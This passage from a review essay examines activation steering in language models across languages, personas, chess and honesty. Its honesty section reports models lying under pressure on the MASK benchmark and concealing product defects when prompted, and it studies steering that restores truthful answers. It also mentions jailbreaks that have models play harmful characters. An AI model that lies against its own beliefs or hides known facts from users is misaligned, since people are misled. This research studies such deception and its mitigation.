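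The share of continuations with the right sentiment hardly changes from Icelandic to Sundanese. The success rate falls because Gemma more often switches out of the language of the opening. Its Sundanese may be too weak to continue the text, or the vector may push it out of a language it could otherwise have kept using. Measuring how often the unsteered model stays in Sundanese would help distinguish these explanations.

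The other two models do far worse in Hausa. Qwen's success rate falls from 45.1% in English to 2.1% in Hausa, and Llama's falls from 65.8% to 9.6%. Gemma keeps about 62% of its English success rate in Hausa, while Llama keeps 15% and Qwen 5%. Qwen stayed in Hausa in 61% of its continuations, but only 5% had the intended sentiment. Laurent and colleagues describe this as a floor effect, in which the model represents Hausa too weakly for the vector to have anything to act on. This is plausible, but it rests on the low success rate it is meant to explain. A separate test of how well each model understands Hausa would make the explanation much stronger.

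Part of the drop may also come from the grading. GPT-4.1 judged the sentiment, and a native Javanese speaker agreed with its labels on 78% of 150 sampled texts. For English, a human reader agreed on 97%.

### Is the vector too large?

Laurent and colleagues also propose that the vector is too large for languages that the model represents weakly. In Gemma, the full multilingual vector has a length of about 5,000 at its largest, while a sentiment vector made from Javanese words alone has a length of about 2,000. Adding the full multilingual vector would therefore move a Javanese activation about two and a half times as far as adding the Javanese one. The researchers actually added a much shorter part of the multilingual vector, because they left most neurons unchanged. If their explanation is right, Gemma might be able to write cheerful Javanese well with a smaller vector.

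Tests at different steering strengths give this some support. When the researchers raised the strength from 0.5 to 1, the English vector, which is longer, turned the output into gibberish in many conditions. Output generally stayed more coherent with the multilingual vector, although Gemma's Javanese still broke down at a strength of 1.

In a more direct test, the length of the vector played only a small role. In Hausa, the English vector succeeded in 54.6% of Gemma's attempts and the multilingual vector in 58.9%. When Laurent and colleagues rescaled the English vector to the length of the multilingual one and used the same strength for both, the English vector's success rate rose to 56.1%. It reached 56.5% when they also applied it at the same layers and neurons. The multilingual vector still produced the right sentiment significantly more often.

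That test compares two vectors in one language, so it can't show why Hausa trails English or why Sundanese trails Hausa. To find out, the researchers would have to scale the vector separately for each language. They selected the best set of layers for each language but used the same strength for all languages in a given model. So the size of the vector, as well as a lack of competence, could still explain the results for Javanese and Sundanese.

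Another control compared steering the selected neurons with steering random neurons in random layers. In Javanese, steering the selected neurons gave Qwen's text the intended sentiment in 27% of attempts, compared with 7% for random neurons. Full success also required the text to be in Javanese, and those rates were 9% and 4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The vector shifted the sentiment, but much of the resulting text was no longer in Javanese.

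### One model at different stages of training

Comparing languages doesn't isolate the effect of competence, because languages also differ in other ways, such as their script or the typical size of the activations. Following a single model through training avoids some of these differences. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) did this in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* with BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model whose developers published copies saved at different points in training.

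For each of 200 concepts, such as "earthquake", the researchers ran sentences with and without the concept through the model and found the 500 neurons whose activity best separated the two groups. To steer, they set these neurons to their typical values for sentences containing the concept, replacing the activations rather than adding to them as a steering vector would. They gave the model no prompt, so the input did not determine the topic or the language.

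When steered using neurons identified from Spanish text, the model produced mostly punctuation after 1,000 training steps. After 10,000 steps, it wrote recognisable text about the concept, mainly in Spanish but with a fair amount of English and some Portuguese. After 400,000, it still wrote about the concept, but mostly in English.

The necessity claim predicts the first change, since steering could not produce text about earthquakes before the model had learned to write. But this is a very easy test to pass, because the model at step 1,000 could hardly write anything, with or without steering.

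The second change is harder to explain by competence. With 40 times as much training, the model should write better Spanish than it did at step 10,000, yet the neurons found in Spanish text no longer made it write in Spanish. Riemenschneider and Frank attribute this to changes in the model's representations. Early in training, it uses largely separate neurons for the same concept in different languages. Later it shares more of them, until any two languages have about a sixth of their top 500 neurons for a concept in common. Setting those neurons then steers the model toward the concept of an earthquake but has little effect on which language it uses.

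The researchers were steering towards concepts, so the switch to English isn't a failure of their method. But it shows that the same method can capture a language at one stage of training and lose it at another, even as the model presumably gets better at that language. Neurons identified from Swahili text never made the model write Swahili. This could be because the model's Swahili was weak, or because of a general pull towards English and Chinese, which it tended to use whichever language the neurons came from.

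### Gains in low-resource languages

Some studies find that low-resource languages gain the most from steering. This can be true even if steering works better where a model is more competent, because a gain measures the difference between default and steered performance. A model that is weak in Swahili may still perform well below its ability by default, while its default performance in English may already be close to the best it can do.

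In *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026) tested how well models understand idioms in 18 languages and dialects. They steered two of the models along the difference between activations for reasoning and for recall. In Llama 3.1 8B, low-resource languages gained about 0.6 percentage points and high-resource languages about 0.2. The largest average gain was 1.26 points, for low-resource languages in a Qwen 3 model with 4 billion parameters. They call the larger gains in low-resource languages a headroom effect.

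These gains are too small to be strong evidence that steering helps. For every language and task, Almheiri and colleagues report the best result from 15 or more layers, which tends to produce a small gain even if steering does nothing. The Qwen model's largest gain was on idioms in low-resource languages, where it showed almost no competence for steering to elicit. It scored about 28%, and guessing would give 25%.

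Kirtane and Huang (2026) report larger gains in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*. They gave models six worked examples in English, followed by a question in another language. Their vector is the average difference between activations on text in that language and on the same text in English. In the main version, they add it to the activations on the English examples to bring them closer to the language of the question. They chose the layer, strength and position separately for each language, using questions that they left out of the final test.

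On mathematics problems in 12 languages, steering raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy from 61.0% to 65.9%. Some of the results show how little the gain depends on a language's resources:

| Language | English examples | With steering | With a random vector | Examples in the same language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 56.0% | 65.5% | 61.5% | 66.7% |
| Galician | 64.3% | 73.8% | 65.5% | 77.4% |
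| French | 61.9% | 70.2% | 64.3% | 65.5% |
| German | 66.7% | 75.0% | 68.7% | 71.4% |
| Basque | 32.1% | 36.9% | 33.7% | 52.4% |
| Spanish | 77.4% | 76.2% | 76.2% | 78.6% |
| Average of all 12 | 61.0% | 65.9% | 62.4% | 68.2% |

Swahili gained 9.5 points, only slightly more than French and German, which gained about 8. Judging from the scores, the test had 84 questions per language, so Swahili's gain amounts to eight questions. A random vector of the same length produced more than half of that gain. But across the 12 languages, the random vector added only 1.4 points on average, so most of the overall gain depends on the steering vector's direction.

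This is the same Llama model whose Swahili vector did so badly in *CLaS-Bench*, but the task here is different. The worked examples in Kirtane and Huang's experiment reason in English, so the model has to understand a question in Swahili but does not have to answer in it. This requires less of the vector, and a model can often read a language better than it writes it.

The last column of the table gives a rough measure of the competence available, because examples in the language of the question are a stronger form of prompting. On average they beat steering, as the necessity claim predicts. Steering did better in French, German, Bengali and Thai, but only by two to four questions in each, too few to suggest that it added a skill. Steering recovered nearly all of the improvement that examples brought in Swahili, but less than a quarter of it in Basque. Llama solved 52.4% of the problems when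 given Basque examples, so it had much more competence in Basque than the vector elicited.

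## Steering personality and persona

A trait such as gloom can affect the tone of almost any answer, whereas an identity such as the physicist Marie Curie has its own content. If competence were enough for steering to work, a model that knows who Curie was should be as easy to steer towards her identity as towards gloom.

### Fifty behaviours in one model

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. (They later retitled the paper *What Can We Actually Steer?*) The behaviours fall into five categories:

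- personality traits, such as neuroticism and extraversion
- misaligned behaviours, such as flattery, deception and power-seeking
- persona archetypes, such as pirates, doctors and vegans
- public figures, such as Curie, Albert Einstein and Alan Turing
- style cues, such as writing in capital letters.

For each behaviour, the researchers wrote five prompts that call for it and five that call for its opposite or for something neutral, and paired each prompt with 20 questions. They computed a difference-in-means vector from the activations at layer 15 and added it at the same layer, with strengths from 1 to 20. The prompted model instead received "You are" followed by a description of the persona and then the question. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the behaviour, and scored relevance and coherence separately.

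| Category | Steered | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The behaviour scores don't capture most of the damage steering does to answers. An answer can sound very neurotic while ignoring the question. Steered answers averaged only 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompted answers. The steered averages cover all trials, apparently including those at the highest strengths, where both scores approached zero, so a well-chosen strength would probably do less damage.

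Bas and Novak give two conflicting accounts of their results and do not reconcile them. In the experiment on steering strength, archetypes and style cues reached the highest peak scores, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower and faded sooner. In the comparison with prompting, personality traits scored far above archetypes. Public figures came last in both, so that result is the safest to rely on.

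### Why the Marie Curie vector fails

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a model's dispositions but cannot inject knowledge. They may well be right about injection, but that can't explain why steering failed here, because the model already had the knowledge. The prompt "You are Marie Curie" gives only her name, so anything the prompted answers got right about her life came from Llama's weights. (One figure caption names Llama 2 70B as the prompted model, but the methods and results sections name Llama 3.1 8B.) GPT-4.1's score measures resemblance, not factual accuracy, but a high-scoring answer presumably includes some correct facts.

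Public figures are a counterexample to the sufficiency claim, but they don't test the necessity claim. Bas and Novak offer a similar reading when they suggest that the vector fails to activate biographical knowledge that isn't already in the context. Their results for style cues also fit poorly with a divide between dispositions and knowledge, because steering often produced capital letters less reliably than prompting did, even though writing in capitals takes no knowledge of the world.

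Averaging over many answers may explain part of the failure. The average keeps what the answers have in common, such as a formal tone or an interest in science, but mostly loses facts that matter for only one question, such as where Curie was born. A prompt doesn't have this problem, because the model can attend to her name at every token.

The choice of layer may also have favoured traits. *Steering at the Source* reports that steering one attention layer's output at a time in a Llama model amplified traits substantially only at layer 14. Layer 15 is next to it, but nobody has shown that layer 15 is a good place to add a vector for a person. Bas and Novak acknowledge that other layers might work better for the behaviours they could not steer.

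A more recent paper, *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026), compares the same role on questions inside and outside its field. It tests steering vectors for six occupations, including a mergers lawyer, a law professor and a cashier. An answer succeeded if a judge model rated it coherent and fully in role. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering raised the success rate from 9.3% to 32.0%, about the same as a role prompt. Steering and prompting had similar success rates outside the role's field (27.3% and 25.6%), but prompting did better inside it (80.0%, compared with 55.6% for steering).

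Steering again does worse on roles that depend on specialist content, and the same model can do better on them when prompted. However, the role prompt also describes how someone in that occupation reasons about the field, which may explain some of prompting's advantage.

In Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised the success rate by at most 7 points and left it about 20 points below the rate with prompting. The vectors seemed sound. When Sampedro Mazon and colleagues extracted each one 30 times, every copy was closer to the average for its own role than to the average for any other. A French vector made in the same way turned Qwen's answers into clean French but failed in Llama at every strength. They added this vector at layer 12 and only after the prompt. *CLaS-Bench* added its French vector at layer 20, and the same Llama model switched to French almost every time. Llama's French is good, so the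 failure most likely comes from the setup, which may also explain the model's weak results on occupations.

### Persona vectors and the assistant direction

Bas and Novak took their method from persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a plain-language description of a trait, which an automated process turns into a difference-in-means vector. Researchers can use the vector to steer a model, or monitor the model by measuring how far its activations lie along the vector. Later work made ten such vectors, one for each end of five personality dimensions, and combined them by arithmetic.

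Changing a trait doesn't necessarily improve an answer. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports that steering an instruction-tuned model against flattery increased how often it objected when it should have from only 16% to 20%. Useful disagreement also requires some idea of what is wrong with the user's plan. A vector for constructive pushback, made from the replies of models with further training, raised the rate to 39%, but it also raised unwarranted objections from 1% to 5%. The original model could therefore object much more often than it did with the first vector.

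A chatbot's default character has its own direction in the model's activations. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. For each character, they averaged each model's activations over its answers. In all three models, the characters differed most in how closely they resembled the default assistant. The researchers computed the assistant direction by subtracting the average activation across the characters from the average for the default assistant.

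When given roles such as economist and debugger, the models usually accept them while still calling themselves AI. Steering away from the assistant persona made them more likely to take on the role completely. Qwen 3 32B, playing an economist, said it was born in São Paulo. As a debugger, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with more than ten years of experience. At extreme steering strengths, the Llama and Gemma models shifted to a mystical, theatrical style.

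These invented identities have plenty of biographical detail, but it only has to be plausible, whereas an imitation of Curie has to be accurate. The prompt had also named the role already, so the vector only had to make the model commit to it. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues similarly got their best single answers by combining a role prompt with a weak vector. The combination raised the success rate by 5 to 8 points over the prompt alone when the text stayed coherent enough to use.

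Lu and colleagues also used the assistant direction to keep models in character. Their method, activation capping, changes an activation only if it has moved too far from the assistant:

h′ = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the assistant direction, scaled to length one, and ⟨h, v⟩ is how far the activation h lies along it. If ⟨h, v⟩ is at least τ, the minimum is zero and h stays the same. Otherwise, the formula adds just enough of v to raise ⟨h, v⟩ to τ. The researchers set τ close to the average for ordinary assistant answers, so capping should change those answers only slightly.

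Lu and colleagues tested capping on jailbreaks, prompts meant to get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. These jailbreaks asked the model to play a harmful character. Capping at several layers cut harmful responses by nearly 60% in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B without lowering performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, emotional intelligence and following instructions. They chose the layers and the threshold using these same tests, so the trade-off might be somewhat worse on new tests. Still, the result shows that a persona intervention can preserve most of a model's competence.

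### Do expert personas make a model more accurate?

Studies of prompting give little reason to expect that steering a model toward an expert identity, such as a physicist, will make it better at that expert's subject. *Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found that telling a model it was a world-class expert did not reliably improve its accuracy on hard academic questions. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference, but that irrelevant details in a persona could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points.

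Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) measured tone and knowledge separately in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a short expert persona and to 66.3% with a long one. Expert personas also lowered scores for coding, but raised them for writing and for extracting information in a set format. A "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on one set of jailbreaks from 53.2% to 70.9%. These results are roughly what we would expect if an expert persona mainly changes how a model answers and adds no content.

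Steering a model toward a role seems at first to improve its performance. *Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour* (Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio, 2025) builds vectors for 29 roles, mostly occupations, and tests them on MMLU questions in seven models. In Qwen-7B-Chat, the mathematician vector raised accuracy in mathematics from 24% to about 30%.

An accuracy of 24% is weak evidence of mathematical expertise, since guessing among four options would give about the same. The electronics technician vector produced the same gain, and the chemist and geneticist vectors came close. For each role, the researchers also chose the layer and token position that worked best on questions in the role's subject, then reported results on those same questions. A separate test checked whether a vector made the model talk about the role when explaining a meaningless symbol. Only 16% of the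 vectors that improved accuracy in the role's subject passed.

*Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering* (Wang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports clearer gains. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features. They built vectors for a mathematics teacher and a quiz contestant from the features that responded most to a role prompt. All the models were told to think step by step, so any gain was beyond what that instruction alone produced.

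| Model and test | Default | Steered | Role prompt | Four worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, common-sense questions | 31.9% | 39.8% | 27.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, common-sense questions | 41.7% | 48.1% | 46.4% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, arithmetic word problems | 37.5% | 45.1% | 75.3% | 81.2% |

The last column shows how much competence the models had. Steering recovered a fifth or less of the gap between the default score and the score with worked examples. When the prompt already contained four examples, steering added only 0.4 points to Llama's score on the common-sense questions. The role vector seems to have elicited a small part of a skill that examples elicit much better, and these results can be explained without assuming that steering added new expertise.

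Steering a model's manner can also make its answers less accurate. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) compared steering with sparse-autoencoder features against simple prompting. Steering produced more of the requested behaviour, but its answers were less accurate. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an accuracy of 46.3% with steering and 66.2% with prompting. A 70-billion-parameter model had 73.4% with steering and 86.9% with prompting.

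### Steering towards incompetence

A persona can lower a model's accuracy more reliably than raise it. Basil and colleagues found that telling a model to answer as a layperson, a young child or a toddler often made it less accurate. Such a prompt lowers the model's performance without reducing its competence.

The best evidence for steering comes from chess, where skill is easy to measure. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models on written records of 16 million human games. He then made a difference-in-means vector for skill from games between strong players and games between weak ones. The larger model played 5,000 games in each condition against the lowest level of Stockfish, a chess program:

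| Starting position | Win rate, no steering | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Subtracting the vector made the model play far worse, but more than 98% of its moves were still legal. The vector therefore did not simply garble the output, though it may have done subtler damage. Adding it in games from the standard starting position barely helped, perhaps because the model was already playing nearly as well as it could.

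After random moves, adding the vector more than doubled the win rate. Karvonen argues that a random opening looks like a game between weak players, so a model trained to predict the next move continues it with weak moves. In support of this, a classifier that estimated skill from the model's activations labelled 99.4% of such games as low-skill. The opening in effect gave the model an incompetent persona, which the vector partly removed.

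In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) examined such a persona more closely in Maia-2, a model that predicts the moves human players would make at a chosen skill rating. They selected positions where Maia-2 makes a serious mistake at the lowest rating but finds the best move at higher ones. Simple classifiers could read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from its activations with about 96% average accuracy. Accuracy hardly changed with the rating, so the activations still contained this information when Maia-2 played badly.

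When set to ratings below 1200, Maia-2 found the best move in these positions 14.4% of the time. Strengthening the relevant sparse-autoencoder features raised this to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features. When Jiao and colleagues retrained only the output layer, accuracy on new positions reached 82.8%. The retraining used the correct moves, so it may have added some skill as well as eliciting existing skill. But most of the gain remained when they trained the layer only on activations from the highest rating. Steering therefore recovered only about two-fifths of the improvement that Maia-2's existing activations could support.

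## Steering honesty and truthfulness

Maia-2's activations contained chess knowledge that its moves did not show. Similarly, a language model can have the right answer to a factual question but give a different one. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates two standards that people often confuse. Accuracy is whether a model's beliefs are true, and honesty is whether its statements match its beliefs. A lie is a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and is meant to make someone accept it as true. Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs in the human sense, so as a practical substitute, the paper uses the answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie.

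| | Honest | Not honest |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | Gives the right answer | Lies. Honesty steering can bring out the right answer. |
| Does not know the answer | Says that it doesn't know | Bluffs. Honesty steering can bring out an admission of ignorance, but not the answer. |

If steering only works when a model is already competent, honesty steering can correct a lie but can't supply knowledge the model lacks. It also shouldn't help a model that has learned a misconception as fact, since that model gives a wrong answer even when it is honest.

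### Inference-time intervention

Early work on steering for truthfulness mostly used *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which does not separate honesty from accuracy. It contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a popular misconception, such as that scholars used to think the Earth was flat. The best model tested in the paper was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for humans, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. TruthfulQA scores a false answer the same whether the model learned the misconception as fact or learned the truth but repeats what people often write.

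In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make Meta's first LLaMA 7B model more truthful on this test. They steered the attention heads, the parallel units in each attention component that look up earlier tokens. They ran each question through the model with a true or a false answer attached and recorded every head's output at the last token. For each head, they trained a linear classifier on these outputs to tell true answers from false ones. Many of these classifiers did no better than chance, but the best one classified 83.3% of held-out answers correctly.

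Li and colleagues kept the 48 heads with the most accurate classifiers. At every new token, they changed each of these heads' outputs x to

x′ = x + ασθ

Here θ is the difference-in-means direction from false to true answers for that head, σ is how much the head's outputs normally vary along that direction, and α is the steering strength. They compared this with putting worked examples in the prompt, using 5% of the questions for each method:

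| LLaMA 7B | True | True × informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 31.6% | 30.5% | 25.7% |
| Steering | 49.1% | 43.5% | 25.9% |
| Worked examples | 49.5% | 49.5% | 32.5% |
| Both | 53.5% | 51.4% | 32.5% |

The middle column is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, because a model could get a perfect score on truth alone by always answering "I have no comment".

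It is hard to say how much of the gain came from knowledge that was already readable inside the model. Li and colleagues report a gap of 40 percentage points between how often a classifier could tell true answers from false ones and how often LLaMA wrote a true answer. They interpret the gap as knowledge the model has but doesn't express. The gap probably overstates that knowledge, because recognising a true answer is easier than producing one, and guessing would give the classifier 50%.

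The steering vectors were the same for every question, so any facts that appeared only under steering must have come from LLaMA's weights. However, a model can become more truthful by writing more cautiously, without recalling anything new. The multiple-choice results suggest that this explains part of the gain. Multiple-choice accuracy is the share of questions on which the model gives a true answer the highest probability among fixed options. Steering raised it by only 0.2 points, while worked examples raised it by 6.8. When half of the questions were available for making the vectors, steering raised it by 3.1 points.

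The same vectors and settings also raised LLaMA's accuracy on questions that don't target misconceptions, from 46.6% to 51.3% on questions people had typed into Google and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU.

### The "I have no comment" problem

*Adaptive Activation Steering* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) made two changes to this method. It grouped the questions by the direction from false to true answers and gave each group its own vector. It also steered more strongly when a classifier rated the current activation as less truthful. In LLaMA 7B, the combined score for truth and informativeness rose from 23.1% to 42.3%, compared with 29.9% for the best version of inference-time intervention. Most of the improvement came from using several vectors. The share of true answers rose by 34 points according to the automatic grader, but by only about 25 according to human evaluators.

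The gains did not carry over well to models larger than 7B. Wang and colleagues found that larger models answered "I have no comment" more often, which lowered their informativeness scores. Larger models usually store more facts, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain this. The steering vectors may be partly responsible. "I have no comment" is the reference answer to some TruthfulQA questions, so a vector that points towards true answers may also point towards that phrase.

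Wang and colleagues report that adding worked examples to the prompt mitigated the problem. All the models in this comparison received the examples:

| LLaMA size | True, unsteered | True, steered | True × informative, unsteered | True × informative, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 43.2% | 54.2% | 39.5% | 46.6% |
| 13B | 51.3% | 67.0% | 43.4% | 46.0% |
| 33B | 52.0% | 65.2% | 42.8% | 49.6% |
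| 65B | 58.1% | 72.3% | 48.8% | 50.4% |

In the largest model, steering raised the share of true answers by 14 points but the combined score for truth and informativeness by less than 2. Dividing the combined score by the share of true answers shows that the share of informative answers fell from about 84% to 70%. Much of the gain in truthfulness therefore seems to have come from the model giving fewer informative answers.

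Later methods suggest that steering doesn't have to make a model less informative. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports raising the combined score of Llama 3 8B by about 17% while keeping more than 96% of its answers informative.

### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

Ren and colleagues built the MASK benchmark to measure whether a model contradicts its own beliefs. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt puts the model in a situation, such as writing a press statement, that gives it a reason to misstate the fact. Other prompts ask about the fact neutrally, several times, to establish what the model believes. A second model reduces each answer to the claim it makes, and a program compares the claims. The results agreed with human labels in 86.4% of 150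 sampled cases.

*The MASK Benchmark* reports that, under pressure, GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of the examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. So models that know more are not generally more honest, although the negative correlation may be partly an artefact of the scoring. The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, and a model with no consistent belief cannot be counted as lying. Smaller models give inconsistent answers more often, which raises their scores. In an online discussion of the paper, one of the researchers wrote that leaving out examples without a consistent belief gave qualitatively similar results.

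The trend is different on TruthfulQA, where *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) finds that in 14 model families, better reasoning went with lower scores among small models and higher scores among large ones. The size at which this reversed varied by family. Despite the paper's title, this is mainly evidence about accuracy, because a model can do better on TruthfulQA just by learning that the misconceptions it tests are false. Newer models still lie under pressure. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), which reports results on the public MASK test for 12 recent models, Gemma 4 26B scored 55 out of 100 for honesty and Kimi K2.5 scored 58.

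Ren and colleagues also tried to improve two Llama 2 models. Instructing the models to be honest raised the 7B model's score by 12.2 points and the 13B model's by 8.8. Training small additions to the weights, so that the activations move in an honest direction, raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points respectively. This training is closer to fine-tuning than to steering, but it starts from the same kind of vector that steering uses.

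### Honesty steering in stronger models

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) used MASK to test steering on seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. It compared steering at a single layer with spreading the vector over many layers, where the strength followed a bell curve that peaked in the middle.

| Model | No steering | One layer | Spread over layers |
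|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | not given | 38.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |

Steering one layer made both Qwen models less honest, while spreading the vector across layers made them more honest. The models had the same knowledge in both cases, so competence can't explain the difference. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because the settings were chosen on a quarter of MASK and the reported results cover the whole benchmark, including that quarter.

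*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains. The researchers made their vector from 50 scenarios in which the prompt describes a mistake the model made, such as missing a security flaw, and a user then asks about it. The honest and dishonest versions differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. The method that scored best on MASK steers a token only if its activation falls on the dishonest side of a boundary, and then moves that activation to a fixed point on the honest side. It raised the score of Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6% to 81.2%.

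Earlier studies had found that steering elicited honesty only weakly. Herbster and colleagues attribute much of their stronger effect to better training examples and a better choice of layer, which fits Góral's results. But the same method lowered Llama's scores on general tests, because many ordinary activations also fell on or near the dishonest side of the boundary. Some of the gain in honesty may also come from evasion, since MASK counts evasive answers as free of lies.

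The honesty vector kept working after further training. Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, which lowered its MASK score to 46.2%. Steering with the vector from the original model raised the score to 79.4%. The fine-tuned model therefore still had the beliefs it was misreporting.

Glover, in *Caught and Corrected*, made vectors from lies that models chose to tell without any instruction to lie. The difference between instructed and spontaneous lies matters because their directions may overlap only partly. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of about 0.5 between them, where 1 means identical directions. In Glover's scenarios, a model learns an inconvenient fact, such as a defect in a product it is selling, and someone asks about it. The prompt then orders the model to hide the problem.

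Without steering, at most 7% of the replies were honest. With steering, 77% were honest in Gemma 3 4B, 89% in the 12B version, 99% in the 27B version and 88% in Llama 3.3 70B. With an added instruction to answer honestly instead of steering, at most 11% were honest. The prompt already contained the fact, so steering only had to make the models disclose it.

A grader can rate a reply as honest even when it is inaccurate. In one scenario, a battery loses about 40% of its capacity in six months. Steering changed the 4B model's reply from a sales pitch to an exaggeration of the problem. The model told the customer that the battery "degrades completely" and was "unfixable", and the grader rated this reply as not deceptive at all.

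*Rift* (2026) reports the opposite result in small models. A deception direction separated lies from honest answers well, but subtracting it from a lying model restored the truth in none of eight cases. The models knew the answers, since they had answered the same questions correctly when honest. Glover suggests that the layer and strength of steering matter, and found that deception could be read at 17 to 60 layers of a model but steered at only 3 to 9. The tasks also differed, because the models in *Rift* had to recall the facts from their weights instead of finding them in the prompt.

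Censored models are a more natural test of recall. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied two Qwen 3 models that often say false things about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models occasionally answer correctly, so they have at least some of the knowledge. The paper compared many ways of making them answer truthfully, using 90 questions with more than 1,500 associated facts.

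Worked examples, fine-tuning on honest answers about other subjects, and having the model continue plain text outside the usual chat format were all more reliable than difference-in-means steering. In the 8B model, fine-tuning raised the share of facts revealed over ten attempts from 26% to 73%. The training data did not mention the censored topics, so it could not have taught the model those facts. This is strong evidence against the sufficiency claim. However, Casademunt and colleagues tried steering at only two layers, and Góral's results suggest that another way of applying the vector might have worked better.

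### Does truth become clearer inside more capable models?

If a truth vector works by using what a model knows, models that know more should separate true statements from false ones more clearly. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) shows how this could happen in a one-layer toy model that learns pairs of subjects and attributes. When a sequence pairs a subject with the attribute the model has learned for it, the contributions of the subject and attribute to the residual stream partly cancel, leaving a shorter vector. Rescaling then amplifies what remains, so the model makes its next prediction more confidently. In this toy model, the truth signal comes from comparing a statement with a stored fact, so it should not arise for a fact the model never learned.

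Studies of real models mostly find that truth is harder to detect or steer in less capable models. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared a single direction with a classifier using the full activations at separating true from false statements. The single direction fell further behind as the share of facts the model could not produce grew. Steering along one direction would therefore miss more of the truth signal in a less knowledgeable model. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) found that smaller models separated true from false statements less clearly, and that interventions on their activations succeeded less often. In *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025), a method that identifies true answers from activity in the feed-forward networks was right 70.3% of the time in Gemma 2 2B and 78.4% in Gemma 2 9B.

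These studies used small models, mostly with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and larger models differ in more than how much they know. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) also leaves open how truth directions relate to what a model writes. In the censored Qwen models, a truth signal was readable even though steering did not reliably bring out what the models knew. Classifiers that Casademunt and colleagues trained on unrelated facts detected many of the false answers about censored topics, and in the 8B model they did almost as well as asking the model to judge its own answers.

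## Steering reasoning and problem solving

A truth vector can at most bring out a fact that the model has stored. In mathematics, a steered model sometimes solves problems it previously got wrong, and it has to work out the solution rather than recall it. If steering added the skill needed to do this, the necessity claim would be false. But scores can also rise because steering makes the model use a better method, such as working step by step, when it already had the skill to carry out each step.

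### A vector from one arithmetic problem

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, report one of the largest gains. They gave Qwen-1.8B, a small base model, problems such as "If a = 5 + 6 and b = 2 + 7, what is a × b?" The prompt began with a solved example that gave only the final answer, so the model also answered immediately and was right 11% of the time. They then trained 32 steering vectors on a single prompt so that adding each one at an early layer would change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. The training did not use the correct answer. Seven of the 32 vectors made the model write out its working, and one of these raised its accuracy on problems with other numbers to 63%.

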